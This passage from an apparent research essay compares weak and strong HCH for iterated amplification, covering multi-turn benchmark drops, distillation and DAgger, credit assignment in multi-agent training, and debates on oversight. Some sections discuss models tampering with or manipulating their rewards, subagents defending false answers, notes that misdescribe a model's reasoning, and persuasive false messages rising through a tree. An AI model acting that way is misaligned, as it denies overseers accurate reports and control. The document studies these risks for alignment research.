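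| Qwen3-14B | 22.4 |

Grok 4.5 had the highest score when it received the whole task at once, but GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell the least when the task came in pieces. So how well a model answers a complete question doesn't reliably predict how well it performs in a conversation. Letting a model look things up doesn't remove the drop either. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested several document retrieval methods, and on average each did worse when the question came in pieces.

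Splitting up a finished instruction is an artificial way to make a conversation, and H would seldom withhold facts she already had. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) instead tested models on patients' real medical questions and the same patients' follow-ups. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 by the second follow-up, and GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. Some of the drop may be because the follow-ups were harder, since they were new questions and not the same task in another form.

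In larger jobs, the length of the conversation adds to the difficulty. *FronTalk* (2026) had models build web pages through a series of requests, in conversations that could exceed 100,000 tokens. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 76.1 in a single turn. Over many turns, it scored 42.0 with a context limit of 30,000 tokens and 47.8 with a limit of 10,000, so a shorter context helped a little.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models get lost because they misjudge what the user wants, not because they lose any ability. If they are right, the problem should be milder in HCH, where the subagent is a copy of the person asking and can guess what she would mean by a vague question. It would not be milder for a model that has only learned to imitate H's answers to complete questions.

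### Removing the model's earlier replies

If a model's earlier replies cause the trouble, H might do better to remove them. Li and colleagues tested this on finished conversations. They kept the user's messages, replaced every model reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write a new final answer. Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose only from 55.0 to 57.7 out of 100.

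That small average again combines large effects in both directions. On tasks with a clear right or wrong outcome, the change turned 50.9 per cent of failed conversations into successes, but also turned 14.7 per cent of successful ones into failures. It raised scores by 22.3 points on tasks that involved calling software functions but lowered them by 13.3 points on coding tasks, perhaps because the earlier drafts of the program were useful. The gains did not come from a shorter context, because in a subset of 264 conversations, repeating "Acknowledged" to match the length of the original replies worked as well as using the word once.

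The researchers then took 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than with the full instruction. They replaced one reply at a time and let the model continue from there, much as H could return to a snapshot and take another branch. In 63.7 per cent of the conversations, at least one replacement improved the result. But most replacements made no difference, and it hardly mattered whether the replaced reply came early or late, so H could not simply go back a fixed number of turns.

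These figures probably overstate how well the method works. With several attempts per conversation, some will succeed by luck. When Li and colleagues reran 60 of the strongest changes twice, only 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs. H would also have to recognise the improved answer without an answer key.

Models seem to need even less of the history in real conversations than these tests suggest. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.2, answer later messages from conversations between people and chatbots, with different amounts of the history. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often worked as well as keeping the full text, and used about an eighth of the context. Keeping only the most recent exchange was often enough too. Deleting all the history made the answers much worse, even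 though 36.4 per cent of the users' later messages made sense without it.

Seeing its earlier replies in full could make a model's later answers worse. In one conversation, a user asked for code that groups data by one method, then asked for a different method. The model carried over a setting that suited only the first method, causing a bug. When it could not see its earlier code, it wrote the new version correctly.

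In strong HCH, these results would favour having H give a new copy a short summary and a pointer to the full record, rather than resuming a subagent or starting from nothing. But the study used another model, GPT-5, to judge the quality of the answers, and everyday chats rarely build up the kind of understanding that takes a subagent hours to acquire. A summary that is good enough for rewriting some code may leave out the step of a proof that H is about to question.

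### Models that call copies of themselves

Recursive language models pass pieces of a long prompt to new calls. The resulting tree of calls resembles HCH more closely than any single conversation does, but each call answers only once.

One-shot calls already help a good deal with long inputs. In *Recursive Language Models*, they helped most when nearly every line of the input mattered. The full system could have a sub-call interpret each line, while a version without sub-calls had to search for keywords instead. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) cites results in which GPT-5-mini with recursive calls outperformed the larger GPT-5 without them on difficult long inputs and cost less per query.

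The benefits also extend to problems that are short but hard to reason through. *Recursive Language Models* reports tests on LongCoT-mini, a set of problems whose parts depend on one another. When the researchers gave the model hints about how to split a problem, it reliably drew a graph of the parts and used a sub-call for each.

The trees have only one level below the main model by default, because the sub-calls are ordinary model calls that cannot delegate further. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated the core experiments with two open models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2, and also allowed deeper recursion. With deeper recursion, the models made redundant sub-calls, stopped following the required output format, and used far more time and tokens. HCH assumes that H divides her work sensibly at every level, but these models did not do so even at the second level.

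As in weak HCH, a parent in such a system can't question a sub-call about its answer. This hardly matters if the sub-call has only put one line of text into the wrong category, because a second call takes little compute. But a sub-call that has read a long document has taken in much more than it returns, and the parent has to have the whole document read again before it can ask about anything the answer left out.

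## Why dialogue makes distillation harder

A subagent that kept what it had read could answer the parent's next question without reading the document again. Developers would have to distil whole conversations to get a fast model that answers these follow-up questions well. The training scheme built on weak HCH distils only single answers.

### The objective for single answers

Let M be the current model and Amp(M), as before, H answering with M's help. Distillation looks for a new model M′ that makes this average as small as possible:

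E_*q* [ ℓ( M′(*q*), Amp(M)(*q*) ) ]

Here *q* is a question drawn from a distribution the designers choose, and ℓ measures how far the new model's answer is from the one H reached with help. For text, ℓ is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that M′ gives to H's answer, which is zero only if M′ is certain of it. Amp(M) is the teacher and M′ is the student. The student's answers don't affect which question comes next, so this is ordinary supervised learning.

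In 2018, Christiano and colleagues tested this objective on their five algorithmic tasks. They recorded the decisions of the hand-written program that stood in for H and trained a second model, H′, to predict them. H′ and the main model then answered many more questions together. The researchers trained the main model on only these questions and their final answers, not on the sub-questions in between.

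The design did not allow follow-up questions. The network answered batches of questions about the same graph or permutation, and the researchers left out connections that would have let one question influence another, because the questions were supposed to be independent.

The training questions also had to cover every sub-question H might ask. To find where 50 applications of a permutation take an element, the program asks about 25 applications, then 12, 6 and 3. If questions about 12 applications never came up in training, the answer for 50 would depend on a guess.

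One part of the 2018 system, H′, faced a mild form of the problem with dialogue. It chose each sub-question after seeing the replies to earlier ones, and those replies kept changing as the main model improved, so Christiano and colleagues had to keep retraining H′. They also answered sub-questions with an average of the main model's recent versions instead of the newest one, which seemed to make training steadier.

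### The objective for dialogue

A persistent subagent receives a message in some state and returns a reply and a new state. The student has to do the same:

M′(*s*, *m*) = (*r*, *s*′)

For a conversation of *T* turns, the natural objective adds up the mismatch at every turn:

E [ Σ ℓ( M′(*s*ₜ, *m*ₜ), Amp(M)(*s*ₜ, *m*ₜ) ) ], for *t* = 1 to *T*

The earlier objective is the special case where *T* = 1, every conversation starts from a blank state, and *s*′ is discarded. With more turns, the formula doesn't specify what it means for the student's new state to match the teacher's, or which conversations to average over.

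### What the student should copy

Suppose the overseer asks the teacher for the area of a football field. Inside the teacher, H writes notes and talks to several copies of M about the length, the width and the multiplication, but the overseer sees only a single number. The student could learn to reproduce any of three things.

| What the student copies | When this is enough | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
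| Visible replies | The transcript determines the teacher's state | Separate branches may contradict each other |
| Replies and written notes | The notes contain what later questions need | Writing the notes takes time |
| Hidden state | Teacher and student store information in the same form | The overseer can't read it |

A student that copies only the teacher's replies can still fail when the overseer compares branches of a conversation. Suppose the Hangman host's pattern fits only "cake" and "lane", and the teacher thinks of each word half the time. The student sees only transcripts, so it learns to say yes to K in half of its games. In a single conversation nobody could tell it from the teacher, because after saying yes to K it will say no to N. But in strong HCH the overseer can ask about K in one branch and N in another. The teacher has already chosen its word, so it says yes in exactly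 one branch. The student decides separately in each branch, so half the time it gives the same answer in both.

Copying the notes as well would prevent this, but the teacher may produce a lot of them. If H's notes and conversations with helpers run to 2,000 tokens and the reply to 100, a student that writes out everything produces 21 times as much text as one that writes only the reply. This slows the student down, and the point of distillation is to get a fast model. Shorter notes take less time to generate, and they worked fairly well in the Hangman tests, but in those tests it was clear in advance that the model would need the word.

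The notes may also describe the student inaccurately, since a trained model doesn't have to reason the way H does. In a dialogue, unlike with one-shot answers, the overseer can ask the student how it got the area. Its answer will describe multiplying length by width, as the teacher did, even if the student got the area another way.

A human teacher has no hidden state that a computer can read out. Even if a model replaces H, the teacher is several models in conversation, while the student is a single model. Developers could stop comparing states and require only that the student's later replies match. Any *s*′ would then be acceptable if it led to the right reply to whatever the overseer asked next. This lets the student find a compact way of remembering, but developers then have to judge what it stored on the first turn by its reply on, say, the seventh.

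### Which conversations to train on

In a dialogue, the student's input includes everything said so far. If the overseer chooses among ten possible follow-ups each time, there are 10,000 sequences of four follow-ups, before counting the different replies. The simplest source of training data is the teacher's own conversations, but these contain only situations the teacher gets into. If the teacher never gives 4,351 square metres as the area of a football field, the student gets no example of how to answer the next question after that mistake.

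The same problem arises in imitation learning, where a program learns to act by copying an expert. A program that learns to steer from a good driver gets most of its examples from the middle of the lane. After one mistake it is near the edge, where it has few examples to copy, so it is likely to make another.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) limits how many more mistakes the student can make than the teacher. Let ε be the chance that the student departs from the teacher on any one turn, measured on the teacher's conversations. Over a conversation of *T* turns, the student can make up to *T*²ε more mistakes than the teacher, because its first mistake can happen on any of the *T* turns and each mistake can spoil up to *T* turns.

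If ε comes from the student's own conversations, the limit is *uT*ε, where *u* is the most that one wrong reply can add to the total error if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If a wrong reply adds only its own error, *u* is 1. The table shows both limits for a student that errs on 1 per cent of turns. The middle column is an example by Kääriäinen, cited by Ross and colleagues, in which each output builds on the last and a mistake persists until another cancels it.

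| Turns | Limit when copying the teacher's conversations | Expected mistakes in Kääriäinen's example | Limit on the student's own conversations, if *u* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 4 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 29 | 1 |

These are worst cases, and the figures in the last column depend on favourable conditions. In a 20-turn conversation *u* can be as high as 20, and then the second limit is also 4. *u* is small if the teacher could rescue the conversation after a mistake. For example, if the overseer asks for the length and width, a teacher in the student's place would see that 4,351 can't be right and say so. If the overseer has already given the number to five other subagents, *u* is large. Snapshots help because an overseer who notices a mistake can go back to before it happened.

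Ross and colleagues propose an algorithm called DAgger, which collects examples from the situations the student reaches. Applied to dialogue, it would work like this:

1. The student talks to the overseer, and the developers save every state it reaches.
2. For each of those states, the teacher writes the reply it would have given.
3. The developers add these replies to all the earlier examples, train a new student on the whole collection, and start again.

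Ross and colleagues tested it on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros., where it did better than earlier methods. The number of rounds it needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of turns if *u* is small. This takes a long time with a teacher as slow as Amp(M). Twenty rounds of 100 conversations, each with 20 turns, require 40,000 replies, and each reply requires work from H and several copies of the old model. A predictor like H′ could write most of the replies in H's place.

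DAgger also needs a teacher that can continue a conversation it did not hold. This works if the student's state is text, because the teacher can read it. If the state is a long list of numbers, the teacher can use only the visible transcript, which may leave out information the student has.

The overseer's questions also change. Once the student can give a correct area, the overseer stops checking its multiplication and asks about something harder, so conversations from earlier rounds become a poor guide to those in the next.

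### Which turn earned the result

Imitation gives the student a target on every turn, so developers usually don't have to work out which turn made a conversation succeed. But Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications would use rewards instead. Developers would learn from the amplified system what counts as a good result, then use reinforcement learning to train the model to achieve it. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times, and training makes the choices from its better attempts more likely.

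If the overseer asks each of five subagents 12 questions and then gives a wrong answer, all 60 replies share one bad score. One reply may have been wrong and the other 59 useful, or all 60 may have been right and the overseer combined them wrongly. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of how developers train teams of language models, Zhang argues that when every decision gets an equal share of the final score, each decision's own effect becomes harder to see as the run gets longer.

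Zhang points out that it is also hard to tell whether consulting a second subagent helped the overseer. An ordinary run doesn't show how the same conversation would have ended without the consultation. Comparing it with other runs isn't enough, because the overseer may ask for a second opinion mainly when a question is hard.

Snapshots can supply the missing comparison, which favours strong HCH. The system can return to the decision and run the conversation with each choice. Two recent systems use related methods. *E³-Orch* (2026) splits training runs into branches at the coordinator's decisions and compares the results. *COLLATOR* (2026) assigns credit to a coordinating model by changing parts of its plan, such as a worker's role or capacity. On three sets of test questions, the method raised accuracy by only 0.8 to 1.2 points, but the workers used 10 to 32 per cent fewer tokens.

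Doing this for every turn takes far more computation. In a 20-turn conversation, trying four alternatives at each turn and continuing each one to the end means generating 4 × (20 + 19 + … + 1) = 840 turns.

### Teachers who cannot be resumed

In the 2018 experiments, a program stood in for H, so the teacher's answers were always consistent. With human participants, a different worker may answer each message, using the written record of the conversation. One worker might include the end zones in the length of a football field, and the next might use the 100 yards between the goal lines. A student that learns from both can give an area that includes the end zones and then, when the overseer asks for the length, answer 100 yards.

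More data doesn't fix this. Suppose that in every situation nine workers out of ten would give one reply and the tenth would give another. A student does best by always giving the majority's reply, but that reply will still differ from the recorded target 10 per cent of the time. Over 20 turns, even the more favourable of Ross and colleagues' limits allows two mistakes. Many of those differences will be harmless, but the training objective still counts them as errors.

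H′ may offer a partial remedy. A model that imitates the workers can be saved and resumed like any other program, so it could act as the same teacher throughout a conversation, although it would still have learned from workers who disagreed with one another.

### Pointers and budgets

In strong HCH, a reply can contain a pointer to the helper whose findings matter most. The teacher can include one because it consulted a helper, but a student that answers immediately, without helpers, has none to point to. If it copies the form of the teacher's replies, its pointers will refer to helpers that don't exist. Developers could have the system create a helper only when the overseer opens the pointer, but then the student would have to refer to findings that nobody has produced yet.

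Because a label such as @2 applies only within one workspace, the student must learn to copy the right label from its input. This part seems manageable because the 2018 model already had a mechanism for copying input symbols.

Each round of distillation produces a new model, but the overseer may still hold pointers to subagents that ran on the previous one. If the subagents' states are text, the new model can read them and continue, though perhaps not as the old one would have. If the states are internal numbers, the new model probably can't use them, so the developers have to keep the old model running or discard the subagents.

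Budgets also require the student to learn, at every step, how many calls to give a helper, when to ask for more and when to stop. Among the 84 works he collected up to May 2026, Zhang found no reinforcement-learning method that explicitly trains the decision to stop.

### Training the coordinator and freezing the subagents

Developers now train teams of models on a much larger scale than in 2018, mostly with reinforcement learning. The models learn from their own runs, including the consequences of their own mistakes, which removes much of the mismatch that Ross and colleagues described. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes the best-documented example, the agent swarm of the Chinese company Moonshot. A coordinating model divides a task, creates subagents and runs them in parallel. Zhang reports up to 100 subagents and 1,500 steps for this version, and 300 and 4,000 for its successor.

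Training updates only the coordinator. The subagents run on fixed earlier versions of the model, and their replies are treated as input from the environment, like search results. The Kimi Team chose this because the correctness of the final answer doesn't show how well each subagent did, and because training all the agents together tends to be unstable.

Rewarding the final result alone was not enough. The coordinator tended to do everything itself, so the developers added a reward for creating subagents. That in turn could encourage it to create many subagents with nothing useful to do, so they added another for subtasks that the subagents finished. The total was

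*r* = λ₁ *r*_parallel + λ₂ *r*_finish + *r*_result

and λ₁ and λ₂ shrank to zero during training, so that by the end only the result counted.

The budget counts the steps on the longest path. If the coordinator uses one step to start three subagents, which take 4, 6 and 20 steps, the stage counts as 21 steps. Splitting the longest job into two jobs of ten steps lowers that to 11, while adding another short job doesn't change the total. On searches for many separate items, the swarm finished up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent, and its accuracy score rose from 72.8 to 79.0 per cent.

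Training the coordinator while freezing its subagents is the reverse of iterated amplification, which keeps H's way of coordinating fixed and trains the helpers. It doesn't distil the team into one fast model, because the trained coordinator still needs its subagents. Freezing the subagents avoids having to decide what they should copy and which of them deserves credit, but they don't get better at their work or learn from the new coordinator's instructions.

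*Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) surveys the opposite arrangement, in which developers train subagents to serve a main model that never changes. For example, they reward a search subagent when the main model answers correctly from the documents the subagent found. This is closer to amplification. If H were the main model, developers would be training helpers to be useful to her, but they would need to know the right answers to assign the rewards.

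### Training both sides

In *From Delegation to Coordination*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained the main agent and its subagents together and tried to give each subagent the credit it deserved. They ran each question four times and compared each result with the average. If two of the four runs succeed, the agents in those runs start with a score of +1 and the agents in the other two start with −1.

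Another model, the judge, then reads each subagent's report and labels it helpful, neutral or harmful. A helpful report in a failed run gets 0 instead of −1, so training doesn't discourage it. A harmful report in a successful run gets 0 instead of +1. A report keeps the team's score if the judge labels it neutral or is less than 80 per cent confident in the label.

They compared this with simpler training on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web.

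| Training | Right answers | Steps on the longest path | Harmful reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, trained on examples | 72.5% | 403 | 12.9% |
| Main agent only, subagents frozen | 70.4% | 422 | 11.2% |
| Both, everyone shares the team's score | 71.0% | 323 | 13.8% |
| Both, with separate labels for each report | 73.5% | 244 | 9.9% |

Sharing the score produced more harmful reports than the starting model did, which fits the Kimi Team's worry about credit. Freezing the subagents brought harmful reports slightly below the starting model's level, but it gave the fewest right answers and the longest paths. The differences in accuracy are small enough that chance may explain some of them, but the drop in steps is large. The method partly solves the credit problem for whole reports, but it can't yet identify which turn inside a subagent's work was responsible. The main agent also still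 sends one brief and gets one report back. A checking step can return a draft for more work, but the exchange ends when the main agent receives the report.

### Subagents that can interrupt

The system in *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to dialogue. A subagent can pause mid-task, explain what is blocking it and ask the coordinator for a different goal, more context, other tools or a larger budget. It then continues with its memory intact. When the researchers removed tools at random moments, the subagents recovered in 92 per cent of cases, after an average delay of 1.67 steps.

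These requests also help to train the coordinator. If a subagent reports that its goal was ambiguous, the coordinator's own model checks whether an earlier instruction caused the ambiguity and, if so, writes a hint about how to improve it. The same model, given the hint, acts as the teacher, and training moves the model's choice without the hint towards the teacher's. This resembles a small round of amplification and distillation, with hindsight used instead of helpers to amplify the model. The examples come from the coordinator's own runs, as in DAgger, and each hint concerns a particular decision.

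A coordinator with nine billion parameters improved on two tests of assistant tasks. In one of them, GAIA2, circumstances change while the agents work, for example when somebody replies to an email.

| Training of the coordinator | GAIA | GAIA2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 29.7% |
| Expert examples | 72.4% | 43.8% |
| Expert examples and final reward | 76.1% | 46.1% |
| Expert examples, final reward and hints | 77.9% | 49.2% |

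The hints add 1.8 and 3.1 points over the final reward alone. But they can only come when a subagent notices trouble. A subagent that has misread its instructions and is confidently doing the wrong job won't ask for help, and that is when an overseer would most want to question it.

The coordinator in this system can change a subagent's budget, and training can improve those decisions, so the system addresses part of the budget problem directly. But each subagent ends when it submits its result, and only the coordinator is trained. *ArcticSwarm* (2026) keeps subagents after they finish, and they later review others' work while retaining the record of their own. The surrounding software saves that record and gives the subagent a new role, so no model has to learn how to store a state.

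None of these four systems trains a subagent to answer the coordinator's follow-up questions after it has finished its task. They avoid inconsistent human teachers by having models do the work and rewarding the results. Rewarding results is easiest when someone can check them, but amplification was meant for questions to which nobody has the answer. The judge that labels reports for Wu and colleagues sees the correct answer, and the final reward in Feng and colleagues' system comes from the test's own evaluator. The Kimi Team use other models as judges for more open-ended tasks.

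## Whether the human still divides the task

Amplification uses H's way of dividing questions in place of an answer key, but once subagents persist, she may have no reason to divide questions at all. A commenter on one of Christiano's posts raised this objection and thought it made the difference between weak and strong HCH extremely important.

The argument concerns a point late in training, when the current model, A, is already better than H at answering the questions she receives. In weak HCH she still has to manage the work, because each copy of A is gone after one reply. In strong HCH she can give the whole question to one copy and keep telling it to continue until it has an answer. If A reasons better than H, her own ideas about how to split the question may only hinder it. This approach requires only that she can return to the same copy, not that messages can contain pointers.

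### What the next model learns

In each round of iterated amplification, H makes only the top-level division of the task. The lower levels exist only because A has learned to imitate her earlier divisions. If H stops dividing tasks, the next model will learn to imitate whatever she does instead.

Suppose A₅ is the first model that outperforms H. From then on, she tells a single copy to carry on for 20 turns instead of splitting the question. If distillation loses nothing, the later models develop like this:

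| New model | What H does with the previous model | What one reply from the new model imitates |
|---|---|---|
| A₅ | Splits the question among copies of A₄ | H's division and her way of combining replies |
| A₆ | Tells one copy of A₅ to carry on | 20 turns of A₅ |
| A₇ | Tells one copy of A₆ to carry on | 400 turns of A₅ |
| A₈ | Tells one copy of A₇ to carry on | 8,000 turns of A₅ |

A₅ came from rounds in which H did divide the questions, so the commenter's conclusion that the whole scheme would no longer use factored cognition is slightly too strong. But every later improvement comes from a model thinking for longer, with H adding nothing, so the scheme becomes a slow model overseeing its faster successor.

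The commenter allowed that this might also work, but it would need a different safety argument. Christiano argues by induction that if H and A are both well-intentioned, then so is H working with A's help, and so is the model that learns from them. Without H's part, someone has to show that a model that behaves well for one turn still does so after thousands of turns of building on its own conclusions.

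Harth, who wrote a sequence of posts on factored cognition, argues that the purpose of dividing questions is to keep each step simple enough for a human to judge, not to make the system more capable. A scheme designed only for capability could skip the division.

Christiano noticed a related danger in a version of his scheme where the model being trained also helps H set the rewards. The model could manipulate the rewards, and the manipulated rewards would then encourage more manipulation. He suggested that H should sometimes work without the model's help, or consult an older version of it, but an H who only says "carry on" never works without the model's help.

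### One long-running copy or many short ones

The objection assumes that A is stronger than H overall. Christiano pointed out that two agents often can't be ranked, because each is better at something. A model could far exceed H at algebra and still be worse at noticing that an answer misses the point of her question. She would then have good reason to stay involved, at least until later models matched her at this.

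Even if A is better at everything, a long run by one copy helps more with some tasks than with others. Someone buying a house might compare dozens of neighbourhoods in each of hundreds of cities on safety, price and walkability. H could give each neighbourhood to a different subagent and lose very little. Research is harder to divide in advance, because the answer to one question often determines which question is worth asking next.

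Harth's sequence includes a simple model of this. Each answer increases a person's understanding by a fixed fraction *c*, so after *t* questions her understanding has grown by a factor of (1 + *c*)^*t*. If *c* is 10 per cent and a person in the tree has time for 60 questions, her understanding grows about 300-fold. Someone who thinks alone and gets only a thousandth as much from each question needs about 57,000 questions to get that far, which takes about 80 hours at five seconds per question. She can then keep going, but the person in the tree has no time left for more questions.

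H can't easily get around this limit by asking a helper which questions to ask. If good questions depend on what she has understood so far, finding them may be about as hard as solving the problem. The model is crude, since real progress stalls and jumps, but it is a reason to expect a long-running copy to do better on hard problems.

Harth thought that strong HCH would help with little beyond missing context. He gave an 85 per cent chance that Ought would not get a structure like strong HCH to solve roughly the hardest exercise in a textbook, using people who were new to the subject and had at most 30 minutes each. But the limit in his model comes from each person's fixed time. If a subagent gets more time with every message, it can switch between asking and answering for as long as H keeps writing to it. Persistence can therefore let H remove the limit by continuing to write to the same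 subagent, which is exactly what the objection describes.

A long-running copy would still break problems into parts, just as most people multiply 12 by 17 in their heads by adding 10 × 17 and 2 × 17. But when one mind does all the work, nobody else sees the parts unless it writes them down, and one mistaken assumption can affect every part.

The copy might also delegate for practical reasons. *Building an internal agent*, a guide for software engineers, suggests having subagents extract specific data from files so that the files don't fill the main agent's context, and running several subagents at once to save time. It says that giving subagents less access is unlikely to make a system meaningfully safer. A model that delegates to save context or time will choose the split that saves the most, which may not be one that H can check.

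Training can also discourage delegation altogether, as Moonshot found when it rewarded its coordinator only for the final result.

### Models trained on short exchanges

A model trained only on single answers is a poor choice for a 20-turn conversation, because it may stick to an early wrong guess, as the models tested by Laban and Hayashi did. At this stage H would often do better to divide the question, because the model was trained on short tasks.

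This protection won't last if strong HCH works as intended. The scheme needs a model that stays reliable throughout a conversation, and H can also leave such a model to work alone. Moonshot already trains its coordinator on very long runs.

Errors can also build up from one round of training to the next. Christiano warned that the chance of a model not being well-intentioned might grow exponentially with each round. If that chance started at one in a thousand and doubled each round, it would be about one in four after eight rounds. He thought amplification would then have to make the system more reliable as well as more capable. H can help make it more reliable by comparing independent replies, which requires work from more than one copy.

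### Telling H to keep dividing

The commenter suggested that, because H is a person, designers could tell her not to do this. She would have no reason to disobey on purpose, but she might not know what the rule forbids. For example, "Check your last answer and improve it" is a sensible follow-up, but it also tells the subagent to carry on.

A limit on the number of messages would be clearer. If H could send each subagent five messages, and each message gave it 15 minutes, no subagent could work for more than 75 minutes. But H could get around the limit by asking for notes and giving them to a new copy. Ought calls this iteration and writes three steps of it as

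*f*(*x*, 3) = H(*x*, 0, H(*x*, 1, H(*x*, 2, "init")))

The innermost worker goes first and receives the question *x*, the number of calls remaining and an empty draft. The next worker continues from whatever she wrote.

Iteration works in weak HCH too, where Zhu's argument relied on it, so H could stop dividing the question even if no subagent persisted. The objection is therefore less specific to strong HCH than the commenter supposed. Persistence does make the problem worse, because a stored subagent can carry forward far more than H will ever look at, while notes have to be short enough for the next worker to read. A rule that banned long chains of notes would also remove much of what weak HCH can do.

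Meta-execution suggests a different rule, under which subagents can run as long as H likes but a tree has to work out each step. In Ought's description, wherever the system would normally ask H what to do next, it asks a tree of workers what an agent in that situation should do, and hides the details behind pointers. For a persistent agent, the situation includes its current state, and the tree returns an updated state along with the action.

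A subagent could then run for 1,000 turns, with many workers each handling a small part of every turn. If each turn took 100 calls, the whole run would take 100,000 calls. The rule would still depend on the workers' behavior, because a worker inside one of these trees could also give her whole task to a strong copy of A and tell it to carry on.

Under any such rule, the system loses whatever a model could discover by thinking at length but H could not reach by dividing the question. A limit of one message per subagent makes the system weak HCH, while having no limit can turn it into one model overseeing the next. The commenter concluded that designers would have to choose how much security to give up for more capability, and that strong HCH isn't simply an improvement on weak HCH.

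This trade-off begins when H sends messages that extend a subagent's work without showing her any more of it. A first follow-up question, such as asking for the length and width behind the subagent's 4,351 square metres, doesn't involve the trade-off because it gets her both a better answer and a better view of how the subagent reached it.

David Lindner describes a similar restriction on training in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2025). Before a model can tamper with its own rewards over several steps, it usually has to take preparatory steps that look odd for the task. A person who doesn't spot the plan still has no reason to reward those steps, so training doesn't encourage them. The same restriction would presumably also discourage useful steps whose purpose nobody could see, just as a rule for H would exclude any route to an answer that she could not have planned.

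### Giving the whole question to teams

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, called HCH an infinite bureaucracy and expected it to fail for the same reasons as real ones. One commenter defended HCH, arguing that H would not have to divide a hard question at all. She could pass it unchanged to something like a scientific community of her copies. Some teams would try different approaches, others would summarise or criticise their work, and others would decide which approaches were promising.

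Pointers would let a team ask whoever posed the question what she meant. Because HCH doesn't have to be efficient, it could spend more than 99 per cent of its effort on checks like these. The copies would also share H's unselfish values, and the defender expected this to prevent much of the friction and in-fighting found in large organisations.

This gives H a better option than telling one copy to carry on. But the safety of such a community would now come from teams criticising one another instead of from short tasks that show each worker very little. Some members would need to see most of the problem and work on it for a long time.

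The defender also admitted that iterated amplification would have the resources for only a much smaller version, which was harder to defend. The original objection was about training, so this defence answers it only in part. H could still ask a second copy of A to criticise the first, which takes few resources and keeps her from relying on a single line of thought.

### Questions that nobody thinks to ask

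Wentworth replied that most people in real bureaucracies already mean well and make many decisions for themselves. In his view, large organisations fail because good ways of dividing a problem are rare, and because people who don't know a subject struggle to tell who has done good work in it. If H can't distinguish a real expert from a prestigious fake, she probably can't identify a helper who can.

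Passing on the whole question doesn't avoid this, because H's written question only approximates what she wants to know. Wentworth gave the example of software engineers, who often receive a full explanation of a problem and still solve the wrong one.

He also objected that defenders answered each problem with HCH by saying the humans in it could take some precaution. These precautions add up to a long, unwritten list of things H has to do, and people don't reliably think of all the right questions on the spot. H could ask her copies to write the list, but they would have to know what belongs on it, and asking their own copies only moves the problem down a level. Watching the system at work wouldn't help either, because an observer who doesn't know a question is missing won't notice that nobody asked it.

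Ought describes a similar circular problem. H could have subagents inspect a record of the entire tree for failures that no single worker can see. But if the system can't yet solve hard problems by combining small steps, it may not be able to reason about such a large record either.

The defender agreed that the list exists and said it is why the system includes a human, since designers who could write it all down would probably not need H. The defender was "pretty confident" that a team of hand-picked people with good tools and a couple of weeks with HCH would find the precautions they needed, and doubted that anyone who relies on people can honestly claim more. A cautious H might also admit that a question is beyond her, which is safer than a wrong answer but no more useful.

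Wei Dai questioned whether experience with real organisations applies to HCH. In economic theory, much of their inefficiency comes from their members' different interests, and copies of H would have few such differences. Wentworth replied that he had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who mostly shared a goal but still had plenty of trouble coordinating.

Another commenter gave an example from a shared house early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The residents trusted one another but spent hours every week negotiating what each person could do. They then agreed that anyone could take risks by paying the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus, and most of the negotiating stopped. Everyone could see from the price how much a risk mattered to the others, which goodwill alone had not shown them. Wei Dai replied that this kind of work is less of a problem for HCH, where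 labour is free.

Wentworth expected repeated messages to bring back some of the usual problems. Even well-meaning people tend to avoid tests that might prove them wrong, or to blame a bad result on someone else's part of the work. A subagent that persists also has earlier answers to defend. He also thought that in a very large tree, persuasive messages would travel upwards whether or not they were true. A copy far down might ignore her task and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know something. If each parent found this convincing, the message would reach H.

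The defence is more convincing about conflict than about oversights. Copies of H share her vocabulary and aims, so they should misunderstand one another less often than colleagues do, but they also share her blind spots. If it doesn't occur to H that a bathtub has an overflow drain, a hundred teams of her copies could check one another's arithmetic and still all agree on 353,000 dimes, an answer that ignores the drain.

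## Checking a subagent that remembers

Copies of H share her blind spots, but they try to help her. A trained model that replaces them may not try to help, so H has to judge from its replies whether it is still doing what she wants. How well she can judge this depends on what the model remembers when she questions it.

### What H has to trust

In weak HCH, H trusts the model to answer one question well. The question contains all the information the model has about the task, so if she doubts the answer, she can reread the question for anything misleading or send it to a fresh copy. A persistent subagent also relies on what it read and concluded earlier, which H may not be able to see.

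| Subagent | What its reply depends on | What H has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot copy | The question | The model answers such questions well |
| Persistent, with notes H can read | The question and the notes | Also that the notes are sound and complete |
| Persistent, with hidden state | The question and a state H cannot read | Also that everything in that state is sound |

Memory also weakens the protection that short messages were supposed to give. Christiano thought a set of 10⁸ possible messages was probably safe. But a subagent that remembers four messages from such a set can have 10³² different histories, which is past the point he thought probably unsafe. To stay within the safe range, the designers would have to limit the whole conversation to about ten words, which is too short to be much use.

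In the ideal version of HCH this matters less, because every subagent is H. She may remember something false, but if a follow-up question shows that two of her answers conflict, she will admit it. A trained model might instead have learned that replies tend to score well when they agree with its earlier ones. It could keep agreeing with its earlier replies without any plan to mislead, much as the models that Laban and Hayashi tested stuck to their first guesses.

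### One false answer and two follow-ups

Suppose the subagent that gave 4,351 square metres as the area of a football field will defend this figure if it can. H asks it for the field's length and width, which are really 109.7 and 48.8 metres.

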